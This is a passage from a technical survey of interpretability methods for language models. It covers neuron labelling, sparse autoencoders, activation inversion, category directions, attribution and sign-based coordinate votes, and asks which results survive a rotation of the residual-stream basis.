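Arora and colleagues then traced how the chat version of the same Llama model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 high-scoring neurons and selected 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups, including "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". Multiplying a group's activations by a constant changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capital of another state.

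One neuron in layer 23 had a large effect by itself. Its automatic description was the word "is" in sentences about state capitals. On most of 50 similar questions, changing its activation could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state. This is strong evidence for the neuron's role because it combines a label with an intervention on many new inputs.

The 23 neurons are less informative about labels in general, because the researchers picked them for their meaningful descriptions and excluded 12 neurons that were active on almost everything. A small circuit shows that a few units are enough to control a behaviour, but each of those units may do other things on other text.

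The automatic descriptions were also often poor. Another group of researchers had generated 20 candidates for each neuron and kept the one from which a simulator best predicted the activations. In one of the agreement tasks, the neuron with the highest score at the subject noun had the description "presence of the token 'podem'" (Portuguese for "they can") for its positive values. Arora and colleagues read the neuron's top examples themselves and found that it takes negative values on plural subjects in English and, less cleanly, positive values on plural forms of "can" in Spanish and Portuguese. The automatic description covered only one word from this broader pattern of grammatical number.

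### Why the result does not transfer to coordinates

Arora and colleagues also built circuits from MLP outputs, the vectors that the feed-forward blocks add to the residual stream. An MLP output has one entry for each coordinate of the stream. The MLP activations determine it completely, so the same update can be written as a list of neuron activations or as a list of coordinate values.

Circuits made from coordinates had to be about 100 times larger than circuits made from MLP activations to have the same total effect, because more of the MLP activations had high scores. The activations' scores were also spread more evenly over the layers, while the scores of the MLP outputs were concentrated in the last two.

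This explains why earlier researchers thought "neuron" circuits were large. They had often used MLP outputs as their baseline, so they were counting coordinates rather than neurons. Arora and colleagues suggest that MLP activations work better because the nonlinearity gives them a privileged basis. The comparison fits that explanation but does not isolate the effect of the basis, because activations and outputs also differ in number and in where they come in the computation.

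The experiment also has no rotation control, so it doesn't show whether coordinates are better or worse than random directions for building small circuits, only that they are much worse than MLP neurons. De Varda and colleagues' results suggest that coordinates might be slightly better than random directions.

### Several labels for one neuron

An MLP neuron can need more than one label. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduces ROTATE, a method that splits a neuron's weights into several parts without running the model on any text. ROTATE first multiplies one of the neuron's weight vectors, *w*, by the unembedding matrix *U*. If *w* is an output vector, the result shows how much the neuron raises or lowers each token's logit.

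They had noticed that neurons with one clear concept strongly affect a few tokens and barely affect most others, so the numbers in *wU* have high kurtosis. They checked this against neurons that earlier researchers had identified as encoding single concepts. The median neuron in that group had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama 2 7B, and 95% in OLMo 7B.

ROTATE looks for a nearby vector *v*, of the same length as *w*, that minimises:

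−*λ* · log(1 + kurtosis of *vU*) + 1 − cos(*v*, *w*)

The first term favours vectors that affect only a few tokens strongly, and *λ* sets its weight. The remaining terms keep *v* close to the original neuron. After finding one vector, the method excludes the tokens that contributed most to that vector's kurtosis and searches again, up to 50 times. Each vector then gets its own description.

ROTATE rotates a single weight vector and leaves the basis of the residual stream unchanged. It measures kurtosis over tokens instead of coordinates. Rotating the whole model does not change *wU*, so high kurtosis in this method is a property of the neuron, not of the stored basis.

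Avrahamy and colleagues tested each description by asking a language model to write some texts that matched it and some that did not. A description passed if the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more than the others. In four layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, 46% to 71% of the descriptions passed, compared with 33% to 49% of descriptions based on SAE features. They also combined each neuron's descriptions into one. These combined descriptions won head-to-head comparisons two to three times as often as descriptions based mainly on top-activating texts.

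MLP neurons are therefore good units for intervention, but the texts where their activations are highest may not show everything they do. Many MLP neurons in every layer add to each coordinate, so a single label is even less likely to cover everything the coordinate represents.

### Sparse autoencoders

Instead of labelling units that the model already has, a researcher can learn directions that are easier to describe. An SAE does this with two steps:

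*f* = *g*((*x* − *b*)*W* + *c*)

reconstruction of *x* = *fD* + *b*

The matrix *W* contains an encoder direction for each feature, and *D* contains the matching decoder directions. The vectors *b* and *c* are learned offsets, and *g* sets most entries of *f* to zero. Each remaining entry is the strength of one feature. Training makes the reconstruction accurate while keeping few features active.

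In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on layer 42 of Qwen3.6-27B, whose residual stream has 5,120 coordinates. The SAE has 131,072 features, of which about 64 are active on a typical token. Its reconstructions explain 70% of the variance.

An SAE's features, like other directions, can be rotated along with the model, so their labels do not depend on the basis in which the model is stored. The SAE's nonlinearity *g* acts on each feature separately, which gives the features a privileged basis, much as MLP neurons have. But *g* is part of the SAE, not the model, so the model might not compute with those features.

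People find SAE features much easier to describe than MLP neurons, at least in a small model. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Trenton Bricken and colleagues (2023) trained an SAE on the MLP activations of a one-layer transformer. An annotator scored neurons and features on a 14-point scale without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the annotator could not form a hypothesis. This does not necessarily contradict Arora and colleagues' result, because they measured how few units could reproduce a behaviour, not how easily a person could describe each unit. Neither study compared coordinates of the residual stream with random directions.

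The main problem with SAEs is that a model does not have one correct dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of 131,000 features shared only about 30% of them. The overlap also depended on the type of SAE. Paulo and Belrose recommended treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the states, not as a complete list of the features the model really uses.

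The features an SAE learns also depend on the size of its dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Patrick Leask and colleagues (2025) found that larger SAEs contained some features that smaller ones had missed, along with more specific versions of features the smaller ones already had. They then trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, and it split many features into parts. A feature for Einstein, for instance, could be described as a combination of features such as "scientist" and "Germany". A small dictionary may therefore be missing features, and even a large one may contain features that can be split further.

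De Schamphelaere and colleagues also trained a dictionary on the same layer with about two million features, 16 times as many as the first. It explained 71% of the variance, compared with 70% for the first, so reconstruction quality is not enough to determine which dictionary size is right.

SAEs can also divide categories in unhelpful ways. Arora and colleagues mention feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several specific ones, and absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. An "animals" feature might stop responding to dogs because a "dogs" feature responds to them instead. The "animals" label would then look correct on most animal texts but fail on those about dogs, which are among the most common.

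A label on an SAE feature can depend on the SAE's size and random starting weights. A researcher can still test whether the feature's direction tracks or influences a property, even if another SAE would not find that direction.

### Writing text for a given direction

A corpus may contain no text that strongly activates a direction. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained a language model to write such text. They call the model a Maximally-Activating Example Metamodel (MAEM) and the general approach "activation inversion".

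The MAEM started as a copy of Qwen3.6-27B. It receives a direction *v* as an addition to its own residual stream and writes a short text. A frozen copy of the original model then reads the text, and the score is:

score = the highest cosine between *v* and the state of any token in the text

The researchers first trained the MAEM on 8 million pairs of directions and texts, then used reinforcement learning to raise the score. Nobody has to label the directions, and anyone can check a text by running it through the original model. The score is a cosine, so it does not depend on the stored basis.

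One test of whether the texts reveal a direction's meaning used 334 steering vectors, which are directions added to the stream to push the output toward a concept. Each vector was the difference between the average state on 48 texts expressing a concept and the average on 48 texts that did not. A separate language model read eight texts for each vector and picked the concept from ten candidates, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

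In the table, a natural-language autoencoder is a model that describes a state in words. It is trained to write descriptions from which another model can reconstruct that state. The J-lens lists tokens associated with a direction.

| What the judge read | Concepts identified |
|---|---|
| Texts written by the MAEM | 95.8% |
| Descriptions from a natural-language autoencoder | 92.8% |
| Summary of tokens from the J-lens | 85.3% |
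| Top texts from a corpus of 10 million tokens | 61.4% |
| Texts from the same model without MAEM training | 19.5% |
| New texts known to express the concept | 99.4% |

The difference between the first two methods was not statistically significant. The result for corpus texts is more worrying for ordinary labelling, because the judge identified the vectors' known concepts from the top eight passages only 61% of the time. Top texts can therefore fail to reveal a vector's meaning, as well as suggest one it doesn't have.

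The task was easier than labelling an unknown unit, because the correct answer was always among the candidates. The 95.8% also covers only concepts in ordinary text. The MAEM scored 69.5% on 128 programming concepts and 42.1% on 38 mathematical ones.

Some failures happened because the judge's label described the wrong property. For the concept "structured lists", all 64 of the MAEM's texts were lists, but their items were about politics, and the judge labelled them by content. Someone who labels a coordinate from its top texts could easily make the same mistake.

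Texts with higher activation also did not produce better descriptions. De Schamphelaere and colleagues asked an explainer to describe each of 512 SAE features from either 16 of the MAEM's texts or the top 16 passages from a corpus. A judge then used each description to pick out new passages on which the feature was active. The judge found 71% of those passages with the corpus-based descriptions and 38% with the MAEM-based ones, which were too narrow because the MAEM's texts were less varied. Even with the corpus-based descriptions, the judge found only 37% of the passages with the weakest activations, which is further evidence that labels based on top texts miss much of a unit's range.

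The experiments covered states from ordinary text, SAE features, steering vectors and directions from small fine-tuning updates, but not coordinate axes. They also included 512 random directions, on which an average text from the MAEM scored only 0.05, compared with 0.76 for states from real text. In a stream with 5,120 coordinates, the best token in an unrelated text of similar length would score about 0.03 by chance, so the MAEM found hardly any text that matched a random direction.

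An ordinary coordinate would probably get a similarly low score. The cosine between a state and a coordinate axis is the coordinate's value divided by the length of the state. For the cosine to reach 0.5, that one coordinate would have to account for a quarter of the state's squared length. An outlier dimension might do that, but it might do so on almost any text, in which case the text wouldn't help to label it.

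A coordinate with a low score could still have meaning, because a direction can carry a small but useful part of a state. A fairer test would apply the method to every coordinate axis and an equal number of random directions, have a model label both, and compare how well the labels predict values across the whole range on new text. If the axes did no better, their labels would not be evidence that the stored basis is special, even if the texts with the highest values looked convincing.

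## How category-level explanations are built, and which survive a rotation

A researcher who distrusts the label on a single coordinate can still study how a model handles animals as a category. One way is to average the residual stream states on texts about animals and compare that average with the average for other texts. Another is to label every coordinate and count the labels related to animals.

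People call the results of both averaging and counting labels category-level, but averaging uses groups of inputs, while counting labels uses groups of coordinates. Groups of inputs, like groups of outputs or concepts, stay the same in every rotated copy of the model, so a claim about them also holds there if the rest of the calculation treats all directions alike. Groups of coordinates change because a rotated copy has different coordinates.

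### Category directions

The simplest construction is the category direction:

category direction = mean state on the category's examples − mean state on other examples

Researchers often divide the vector by its length. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, used the normalised vector to follow concepts such as credibility and negation through the layers of 35 models.

Suppose the mean state is (3, 1) on animal texts and (1, 1) on other texts, so the category direction is (2, 0). Rotating the model by 45 degrees turns the means into (1.41, 2.83) and (0, 1.41). Their difference is (1.41, 1.41), which is (2, 0) rotated by the same angle. The category direction rotates with the model for any angle, because rotating the states before averaging them gives the same result as rotating their average.

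Henry describes how Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) built directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, they averaged the model's states over a set of stories and subtracted the average for all emotions. They found that similar emotions had similar directions and that adding the directions to the stream changed the model's behaviour, and neither finding refers to a coordinate.

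However, a category direction is specific to a layer. Henry's companion paper, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), followed 17 concepts through 29 models and found that their directions keep turning as later layers add to the stream. This turning happens within one model and is unrelated to rewriting the model in another basis. Henry compared each concept's direction before and after the stretches of layers in which the concept takes shape. The average cosine was only 0.285, and in 15.4% of cases the two directions were almost perpendicular. The average depends partly on how the method divides up the layers, since a direction has more room to turn in a longer stretch. Still, an "animals" direction from layer 10 may be a poor guide to animals at layer 20.

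A direction can also be useful outside the model it came from. McCann reports that a rotation fitted between two separately trained copies of a model also maps steering vectors from one copy to the other.

### Concept activation vectors

Been Kim and colleagues (2018) took a different approach in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, which introduced TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). They trained a linear classifier to separate a network's states on examples of a concept from its states on other examples. The concept activation vector, *v*, is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points to the concept's side. If *g*(*x*) is the gradient of an output with respect to the state *x*, then:

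sensitivity to the concept = *g*(*x*) · *v*

TCAV score = share of inputs for which *g*(*x*) · *v* is positive

A score of 0.9 for stripes and the output "zebra" would mean that a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score on 90% of zebra images.

In a rotated copy, the gradient turns with the state, so the score stays the same as long as *v* turns too. Whether *v* turns depends on how the researcher trains the classifier. A penalty on the sum of the squared weights causes no problem, but a penalty on the sum of their absolute values does. The second penalty is 2 for the weights (2, 0) and 2.83 for their rotated version, (1.41, 1.41), so training favours directions along the stored axes. Rescaling each coordinate to the same variance before training can also tie the result to the stored basis.

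Rescaling may matter little in practice. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) splits the variation among a model's hidden states into parts that depend on the word, on its grammatical class and on the interaction between the two. In a 125-million-parameter model, rescaling left the interaction's share at 0.095 and changed the class's share from 0.074 to 0.072.

The TCAV score also ignores the size of an effect. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, point out that a concept's contribution depends on both how strongly it is present and how sensitive the model is to it. Adding stripes to a picture of a plain horse might greatly raise its zebra score, but stripes contribute nothing to its current score.

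### Categories that need several directions

*Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months of the year in another. A single direction cannot give a day's position on the circle, though it might separate days from other words. Averaging the seven days also loses their positions, because the average of evenly spaced points on a circle is its centre. Intervention experiments on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B showed that the models use these circles for calendar arithmetic.

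For such a category, a researcher can measure how much of a state lies in a subspace, such as the plane of the circle. If the columns of *P* are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, then:

share of energy in the subspace = |*xP*|² / |*x*|²

"Energy" here means squared length. For the state (3, 1), the share of energy along the direction (1, 0) is 9/10. After the 45-degree rotation, the state is (1.41, 2.83), the direction is (0.71, 0.71), and the share is still 9/10. But if the researcher defines the subspace as "coordinate 1" and keeps that definition after the rotation, the share falls to 2/10.

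Stretching the stream, unlike rotating it, can change a share of energy. If a later matrix doubles the first coordinate, (3, 1) becomes (6, 1) and the share rises from 90% to 97%. Shares therefore describe one stage of the model, as directions do. *Everyone Was Right* measured its shares both in the last hidden layer and after the unembedding. The interaction's share differed by at most 0.045 between the two, while grammatical class had a somewhat larger share after the unembedding.

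### Output words and input tokens

A category can also consist of output words. If *x* is the final state after normalisation and *u* is a word's unembedding vector, then:

mean logit = average of *x* · *u* over the category's words = *x* · (average *u* of those words)

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a category's mean logit is informative only when compared with the logits of other words. *Lexical Reference Frames* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the average over the whole vocabulary from each logit. If a category contains "fur" and "species", with logits of 4 and 2, and the vocabulary average is 1, the category's centred mean is 2. This number depends only on the outputs, so a rotation cannot change it. The prediction direction in Guda's study corresponds to a category containing only the word that the model ranks highest.

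Averaging the logits of a category's words does not give the category's probability. Two words with logits of 6 and 0 have the same mean logit as two words with logits of 3 each. But softmax exponentiates each logit, which gives the first pair a total weight of about 404 and the second about 40.

On the input side, token attribution gives every token a score for its contribution to one prediction. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) calls the score signed if it distinguishes tokens that raised the prediction from tokens that lowered it. A simple version multiplies a token's starting state, *x*, by the gradient of the chosen logit with respect to that state, *g*. The score for a category is then:

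category attribution = sum of *x* · *g* over the category's tokens

In a passage about an owl, a fox and a lorry, this would be the owl's score plus the fox's.

### Splitting a score by coordinate

Each dot product in these formulas is a sum with one term per coordinate. With the state (3, 1) and the gradient (1, −1), the terms are 3 and −1 in the stored basis and 2 and 0 after a 45-degree rotation. The state's total contribution is 2 in both bases, but the first coordinate's contribution changes from 3 to 2.

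Other ways of combining the same terms give a different answer after the rotation:

| Summary of the coordinate terms | Stored basis | Rotated basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2 | 2 |
| Sum of absolute values | 4 | 2 |
| Sum of the positive terms | 3 | 2 |
| Largest term | 3 | 2 |
| Number of nonzero terms | 2 | 1 |

*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026), a paper on vision models, points out that a method that scores each channel needs an extra rule to produce one score for a whole vector, and different rules can give different scores. Its method avoids this choice by scoring the vector directly.

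Unlike coordinate scores, token scores are the same in every basis, so a researcher can safely add only the positive ones or report the positive and negative totals separately.

A score can stay the same under every rotation and still be misleading. In *READ* (2026), a method for explaining the predictions of video models, the final normalisation causes this problem. Taking the dot product of each contribution with the output's weight vector splits the logit exactly, but it can give credit to a contribution that only lengthens the state. Such a contribution should get none, because normalisation removes the effect of the state's length, so the logit does not change.

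For example, suppose the state is (3, 1) and the weight vector is (1, −1). After division by the state's length, the logit is 2/3.16, or 0.63. Adding another (3, 1) gives (6, 2), and the logit is still 0.63. The addition's dot product with the weight vector is 2, even though the addition does not change the logit. Removing the part of the weight vector that lies along the state leaves (0.4, −1.2), and the addition's dot product with this vector is 0, which is correct. The correction matters in the video model, where the part to be removed was 32% to 44% of the weight vector.

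Even the corrected vector is accurate only for small changes. The typical block in *READ* moved the state by 23.8% of the state's length, and the first block moved it by 97%. The method therefore averages the gradient along the path from the state before each block to the state after it.

Arora and colleagues raise a broader problem with attribution inside a network. Integrated Gradients was designed to satisfy a set of axioms, but several later adaptations of it to internal units need not satisfy them. One axiom requires the scores to add up to the change in the output. Without it, the total for a category may not correspond to any actual change.

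### Sorting units into categories

Grouping coordinates adds a step whose result can change under rotation. Suppose a researcher calls a coordinate an animal coordinate if the category direction has an entry of at least 1.5 there. With the direction (2, 0), coordinate 1 passes. In the rotated copy, the direction is (1.41, 1.41) and no coordinate passes. Lowering the threshold to 1.4 doesn't solve the problem, because one coordinate then passes in the original and two pass in the copy. In a stream with 4,096 coordinates, a random rotation would give a direction of the same length entries with a typical size of only 0.03.

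The researcher can still find the same group again in the stored model. The sign patterns that Nalagatla and colleagues collected for 175 concepts are groups of this kind. But the number of coordinates in a group depends on the stored basis as well as on how the model handles the concept of animals.

Grouping works better for units with their own nonlinearity. Dreyer and colleagues developed SemanticLens, which labels the neurons of image classifiers and sorts them into parent categories. It collects the images that activate a neuron most and crops them to the relevant part. A second model, such as CLIP, turns the crops into vectors in a space that also contains text, and the average of these vectors represents the neuron. SemanticLens then gives the neuron the label whose text vector is most similar to this average, or no label if none is similar enough.

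Of the 2,048 neurons in the last layer of a ResNet50, 146 got the label "dog", 34 got "insect" and 31 got "bird". Labels for textures and colours were relatively more common in early layers, and labels for animals and objects in later ones. Categories can also have several levels. In the class "ox", for example, three neurons for horns belong to "head", which belongs to "body parts".

The labels also revealed a weakness in the classifier, which seemed to recognise oxen partly by the palm trees, carts and Indian people that often appear with them in photographs. Dreyer and colleagues generated pictures of these things without an ox. When a picture contained only one of them, the "ox" score separated it from real ox photographs almost perfectly. When it contained all three, "ox" was among the classifier's top five answers more than half the time. This is much stronger evidence for the labels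 than a tidy list of categories could be, because the researchers used the labels to predict mistakes on new images.

The counts of dog and insect neurons are meaningful because ResNet50 applies a ReLU to each of these units. In vision transformers, the units that feed the final linear layer have no ReLU and can be negative, so Dreyer and colleagues labelled the high and low ends of each unit separately. These units are more like coordinates of the residual stream, so a count of "dog" units among them would need to be compared with counts from rotated copies.

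### Describing a state in the model's own words

A vocabulary reference frame describes a state by its relation to words instead of by coordinates. At the last layer this is easy, because the unembedding matrix already gives a score for every word. A middle layer is harder to read, because the remaining layers will still change the state. In *Lexical Reference Frames*, Gu and colleagues therefore define a word's direction at a given layer as:

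*b* = gradient of the word's centred logit with respect to the state at that layer

This direction depends on the context because the remaining layers combine the state with information from other tokens. Gu and colleagues found that it varies greatly between texts. They prove that if a word's directions in different texts have an average cosine of *κ* with each other, no fixed direction can have an average cosine above √*κ* with them. In the middle layers of SmolLM3-3B and OLMo3-7B, this limit was 0.30 and 0.35, so the average cosines between texts were only about 0.09 and 0.12.

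The paper's own method, LexFrame, passes the state through the model's remaining layers but limits how often information can move between positions. With one round of attention allowed, its directions had an average cosine of 0.97 with the true ones in both models. Its next-token predictions from each layer differed from the model's final output by about 0.15 nats on average, a small difference.

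A rotation turns the gradient and the state together, so each word's score stays the same. Gu and colleagues worked with single tokens, but averaging the scores of all animal words would give a category score at any layer. Their limit also applies to category directions, which are fixed for each layer. A direction can separate animal texts from others very well and still be far from the one that would most raise the logit of "bird" in a particular sentence. The average direction for a whole category may vary less between contexts than the direction for a single word.

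Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2026), in *SemRF*, describe states with a smaller set of chosen words, called anchors. They require two checks before anyone interprets the scores. If one builds a state from known amounts of the anchors, reading it must return roughly the same amounts. The anchors must also account for most of the state being studied:

unexplained part = |*x* − projection of *x* onto the anchors' subspace| / |*x*|

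The share of energy in the subspace is 1 minus the square of this number. Both checks give the same result in every rotated copy. The second check is especially important because the method assigns each state to the anchor with the highest score. If the anchors are "animal", "vehicle" and "food", even a state about contract law will be put in one of these categories. A large unexplained part would show that none of them fits.

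### A practice without a standard

Few researchers explicitly limit their claims about the residual stream to categories. The clearest example is Kong and colleagues. They made this choice because single coordinates depend on the basis, but their counts of labelled coordinates depend on it too.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, addresses the same concern differently. It describes directions in the residual stream as "not especially meaningful" because the stream has, to a first approximation, no privileged basis. The researchers trained SAEs and labelled individual features after checking that the features did not correlate strongly with any coordinate.

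Reporting results only by category is therefore a practice some researchers have adopted, not an established standard. Readers can't tell from the word "category" whether a result depends on the basis, so they have to check what the researchers grouped.

### What averages hide

Opposite effects can cancel in an average. If a change to the stream raises the logit of "fur" by 3 on texts about mammals and lowers it by 3 on texts about fish, the average effect over animals is zero. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that the change does nothing.

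Two equal averages can also come from very different behaviour. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, address this problem for MLP neurons and attention channels. For a neuron with activation *a* and output vector *w*, in a block that adds an update with direction *d* to the stream, the score is:

*e* = *a* × (*w* · *d*)

The scores of all the neurons in the block add up to the length of the update, and rotating the stream does not change any score. RACE collects the scores on many tokens from one domain, such as computer code, and ranks neurons by a cautious lower estimate of each neuron's average score.

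Suppose one neuron scores 2 on every token, while another scores 20 on one token in ten and 0 on the rest, so both average 2. With 100 tokens, RACE's lower estimate is about 1.9 for the steady neuron and 1.0 for the erratic one. With 10,000 tokens, the estimates are 2.0 and 1.9. RACE measures uncertainty about the average, which shrinks with more data even if the neuron is just as erratic. A researcher would also have to report the spread of the scores to distinguish these neurons in a large sample.

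This may be why RACE did only slightly better than plain averages in one test. Wang and colleagues used each method on coding problems to choose five MLP neurons in each layer of Qwen3-4B, then set those neurons to zero. Their index of how specifically this harmed coding was 2.91 with RACE and 2.79 with plain averages. RACE had a clearer advantage in a larger model with neurons chosen for mathematics, scoring 1.65 against 1.35.

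The coding result also shows that a broad category can mix different things. Zeroing RACE's neurons reduced accuracy from 83.5% to zero on one coding benchmark, but only from 82.3% to 74.3% on the one Wang and colleagues used to choose them. A general loss of coding ability should have greatly reduced both scores. The neurons may instead control something narrower, such as the format of an answer.

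A narrower category gave a more convincing result. Wang and colleagues scored neurons on 1,000 Python statements that contain a comprehension, a compact way to build a list or similar collection. When they set ten neurons per layer to zero, the number of answers with a comprehension fell from 55 to 16 on one benchmark and from 36 to 14 on another. Most of the answers that still had one were still correct.

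RACE worked less well on attention channels, which Wang and colleagues attribute to domains sharing them more widely. The choice of basis could be another reason. One can rotate the values inside an attention head and compensate in the output matrix without changing the head's output, so the architecture makes a single channel no more special than a coordinate of the stream.

### Who chooses the categories

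The results also depend on categories that people choose. In SemanticLens's list of labels, "animals" includes "man", "woman" and "baby", and "mouse" appears under both animals and objects. Other researchers might reasonably sort these words differently and get different counts from the same neurons.

The choice of examples also affects how strongly the results support a claim such as "the model represents genre". *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (2025) trained probes to recognise a text's genre from a model's internal states. The best probes reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.98 on synthetic texts, but only 0.71 on CORE, a harder dataset, possibly because CORE's genres resemble each other more.

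### Readable but not necessarily used

A model can contain information about a category without using it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that the residual stream of a model answering questions about images held information about nearly everything in the scene. Probes could recover the colour and number of background objects almost perfectly, even when the question was about something else. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026) cautions that a successful probe shows a correlation, and that the model may not use that information for its prediction.

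Conversely, a category direction can miss a difference that the states contain. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), a probe on a speech model's states distinguished angry, happy and surprised speech with 67.8% accuracy at layer 24, where guessing would give 33.3%. But the directions for steering towards these emotions were very similar, which limited how well they could produce one emotion rather than another.

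Simple geometry can produce this result. If the average state is (0, 0) for neutral speech, (5, 1) for angry speech and (5, −1) for happy speech, the two directions away from neutral have a cosine of 0.92. These directions mostly capture what the two emotions have in common, although the second coordinate separates the emotions. Subtracting the happy average from the angry one gives (0, 2), which captures the difference between them. The meaning of a category direction therefore depends partly on which examples the researcher uses for comparison.

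## What happens when groups of coordinates are read or changed

A group of coordinates can identify a category even if no single coordinate in it deserves a label. *Bag of Dims* (Nalagatla, 2026) makes the strongest case for such groups. Nalagatla argues that a model's features can already be read from the stored coordinates, so researchers don't need to search for better directions. The method requires no training, and its scores are comparable to those of a trained SAE. Nalagatla and colleagues revised many of the measurements in a later version of the paper, *The Signs Were Always There*.

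### Reading a category by vote

The method uses only the sign of a coordinate's value and ignores its size. Nalagatla treats the sign as the content and the size as the model's confidence in it. He first runs every token in the vocabulary through the model by itself and records the signs at one layer. As in the later version, he then uses 50 example tokens to select the coordinates that score at least 0.75, and scores a new token by the share of those coordinates that have the expected sign.

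Each coordinate's score is an AUC (area under the curve). It is the probability that a random member of the category ranks above a random other token, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If a coordinate is positive on a share *p* of the examples and a share *q* of the vocabulary, then:

AUC = (1 + |*p* − *q*|) / 2

A coordinate that is positive on 90% of animal words and 30% of all tokens therefore scores 0.8.

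A group of coordinates can identify a category well even if each one does so only weakly. Suppose each coordinate has the expected sign on 75% of animal words and 25% of other tokens, so it scores 0.75 alone. If their errors are independent, a vote of five coordinates scores 0.95 and a vote of nine scores 0.99.

Nalagatla tested 175 categories, including emotions, professions and parts of computer code, in four language models:

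| Model | Categories with a coordinate at 0.75 or above | Best single coordinate (average AUC) | Group vote (average AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 161 | 0.801 | 0.980 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 137 | 0.772 | 0.975 |
| Mistral 7B | 175 | 0.844 | 0.993 |
| Qwen3-32B | 154 | 0.792 | 0.978 |

The later version puts a start-of-text marker before each token, as in training. This raised the score of the best single coordinate to between 0.854 and 0.877, and that of the group vote to between 0.998 and 1.000.

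The first version's group score of 0.975 for Gemma is hard to reconcile with the stated threshold. At the layer in the table, Nalagatla counts an average of only 1.7 qualifying coordinates per category, and a vote of two coordinates that each score about 0.77 can't reach 0.975. The groups were probably much larger and selected with a looser threshold. Nalagatla mentions about 200 coordinates per category in a separate comparison on the same model.

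Groups built from isolated tokens also capture some meaning from context. In Qwen 3.5-4B, the word "train" matched 93% of the vehicle group's signs in a sentence about a vehicle, but only 45% in "train the network". Nalagatla tested 77 such pairs of sentences. The word scored higher in the sentence that fitted the category in 77% to 80% of pairs in three of the four models, and in 60% of pairs in Qwen3-32B.

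The groups are mostly specific to a layer. Nalagatla suggests, for example, that coordinate 847 might encode "animal" at layer 24 and something completely different at layers 8 and 32. He measured the overlap between the groups for the same category at different layers, dividing the number of coordinates they share by the number that appear in either group, and found an average of 0.042. He calls this chance level, but the chance level depends on the size of the groups. Groups of 20 and 65 coordinates, the average sizes at layers 8 and 24 of Qwen 3.5-4B, would overlap by only about 0.006 by chance. A few coordinates may therefore keep their role, but a label from one layer is still a poor guide to another.

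### Comparison with a trained dictionary

Nalagatla compared the vote with a released Gemma 3-4B SAE with about 16,000 features. The vote averaged 0.952 over the 175 categories, and the best single SAE feature averaged 0.824. A trained classifier combining twenty SAE features reached 0.958.

The comparison between the vote and a single SAE feature favours the vote in three ways. The vote uses about 200 coordinates, against one feature. The feature chosen is the one with the highest average activation on the examples, which may not be the one that best separates them from other tokens. The first version also used the same examples to build and test the detectors.

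Nalagatla and colleagues corrected the last problem by holding back a fifth of the examples, and they gave both methods identical states with the start-of-text marker. The gap narrowed, with results of 0.990 and 0.971. This test used the 153 categories with at least ten usable examples, half of which had about 11 or fewer. With so few examples, some coordinates qualify by luck. The median group had 41 coordinates, against 5 for random sets of tokens.

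A harder test was to recognise properties of whole documents, such as the topic of a news story, the language of a text or a person's profession. It used 16,000 sign groups built from the unembedding matrix alone, without running the model on any text. A classifier using one group was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 89.1% for one using a single SAE feature. Accuracy was 94.6% with 50 groups and 94.4% with 50 SAE features.

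There is a good case for reading stored coordinates in groups, because the method takes little compute, works in several models and is almost as accurate as a trained dictionary. It is less clear what its success shows about the coordinates, because a vote over signs could work just as well in a random basis.

### Why signs may work in any basis

If two states *x* and *y* have an angle *θ* between them and we rotate the model at random, each new coordinate of *x* is the dot product of *x* with a random direction *r*. The matching coordinate of *y* is the dot product of *y* with the same *r*.

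Only the part of *r* that lies in the plane of *x* and *y* affects these two numbers, and that part is equally likely to point anywhere around a circle. The dot product with *x* is positive when *r* points into the half of the circle centred on *x*, and likewise for *y*. The two half-circles differ in two arcs of angle *θ* each, so the signs disagree with probability 2*θ*/2π. This gives:

expected share of coordinates with the same sign = 1 − *θ*/π

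For example, the states (3, 1) and (1, 3) are 53 degrees apart, and both coordinates agree in sign in the stored basis. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the states become (1.41, 2.83) and (−1.41, 2.83), and only the second coordinate agrees in sign. Averaged over all rotations, the share of coordinates that agree in sign is 1 − 53/180, or about 70%.

In a random basis, two perpendicular states agree on 50% of their signs on average, and two states with a cosine of only 0.2 agree on about 56%. In a stream with 2,560 coordinates, the share typically varies by about one percentage point from one random basis to another, so even this weak similarity is easy to detect. Engineers find near-duplicate documents in the same way, by comparing the signs of the document vectors' dot products with random directions.

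The signs of a single state's coordinates also preserve much of its direction. If the coordinates follow a normal distribution with mean 0, replacing each one with +1 or −1 according to its sign gives a vector whose cosine with the original is √(2/π), or about 0.80. The coordinates of a randomly rotated state approximately follow such a distribution, because a random rotation spreads out any extreme values.

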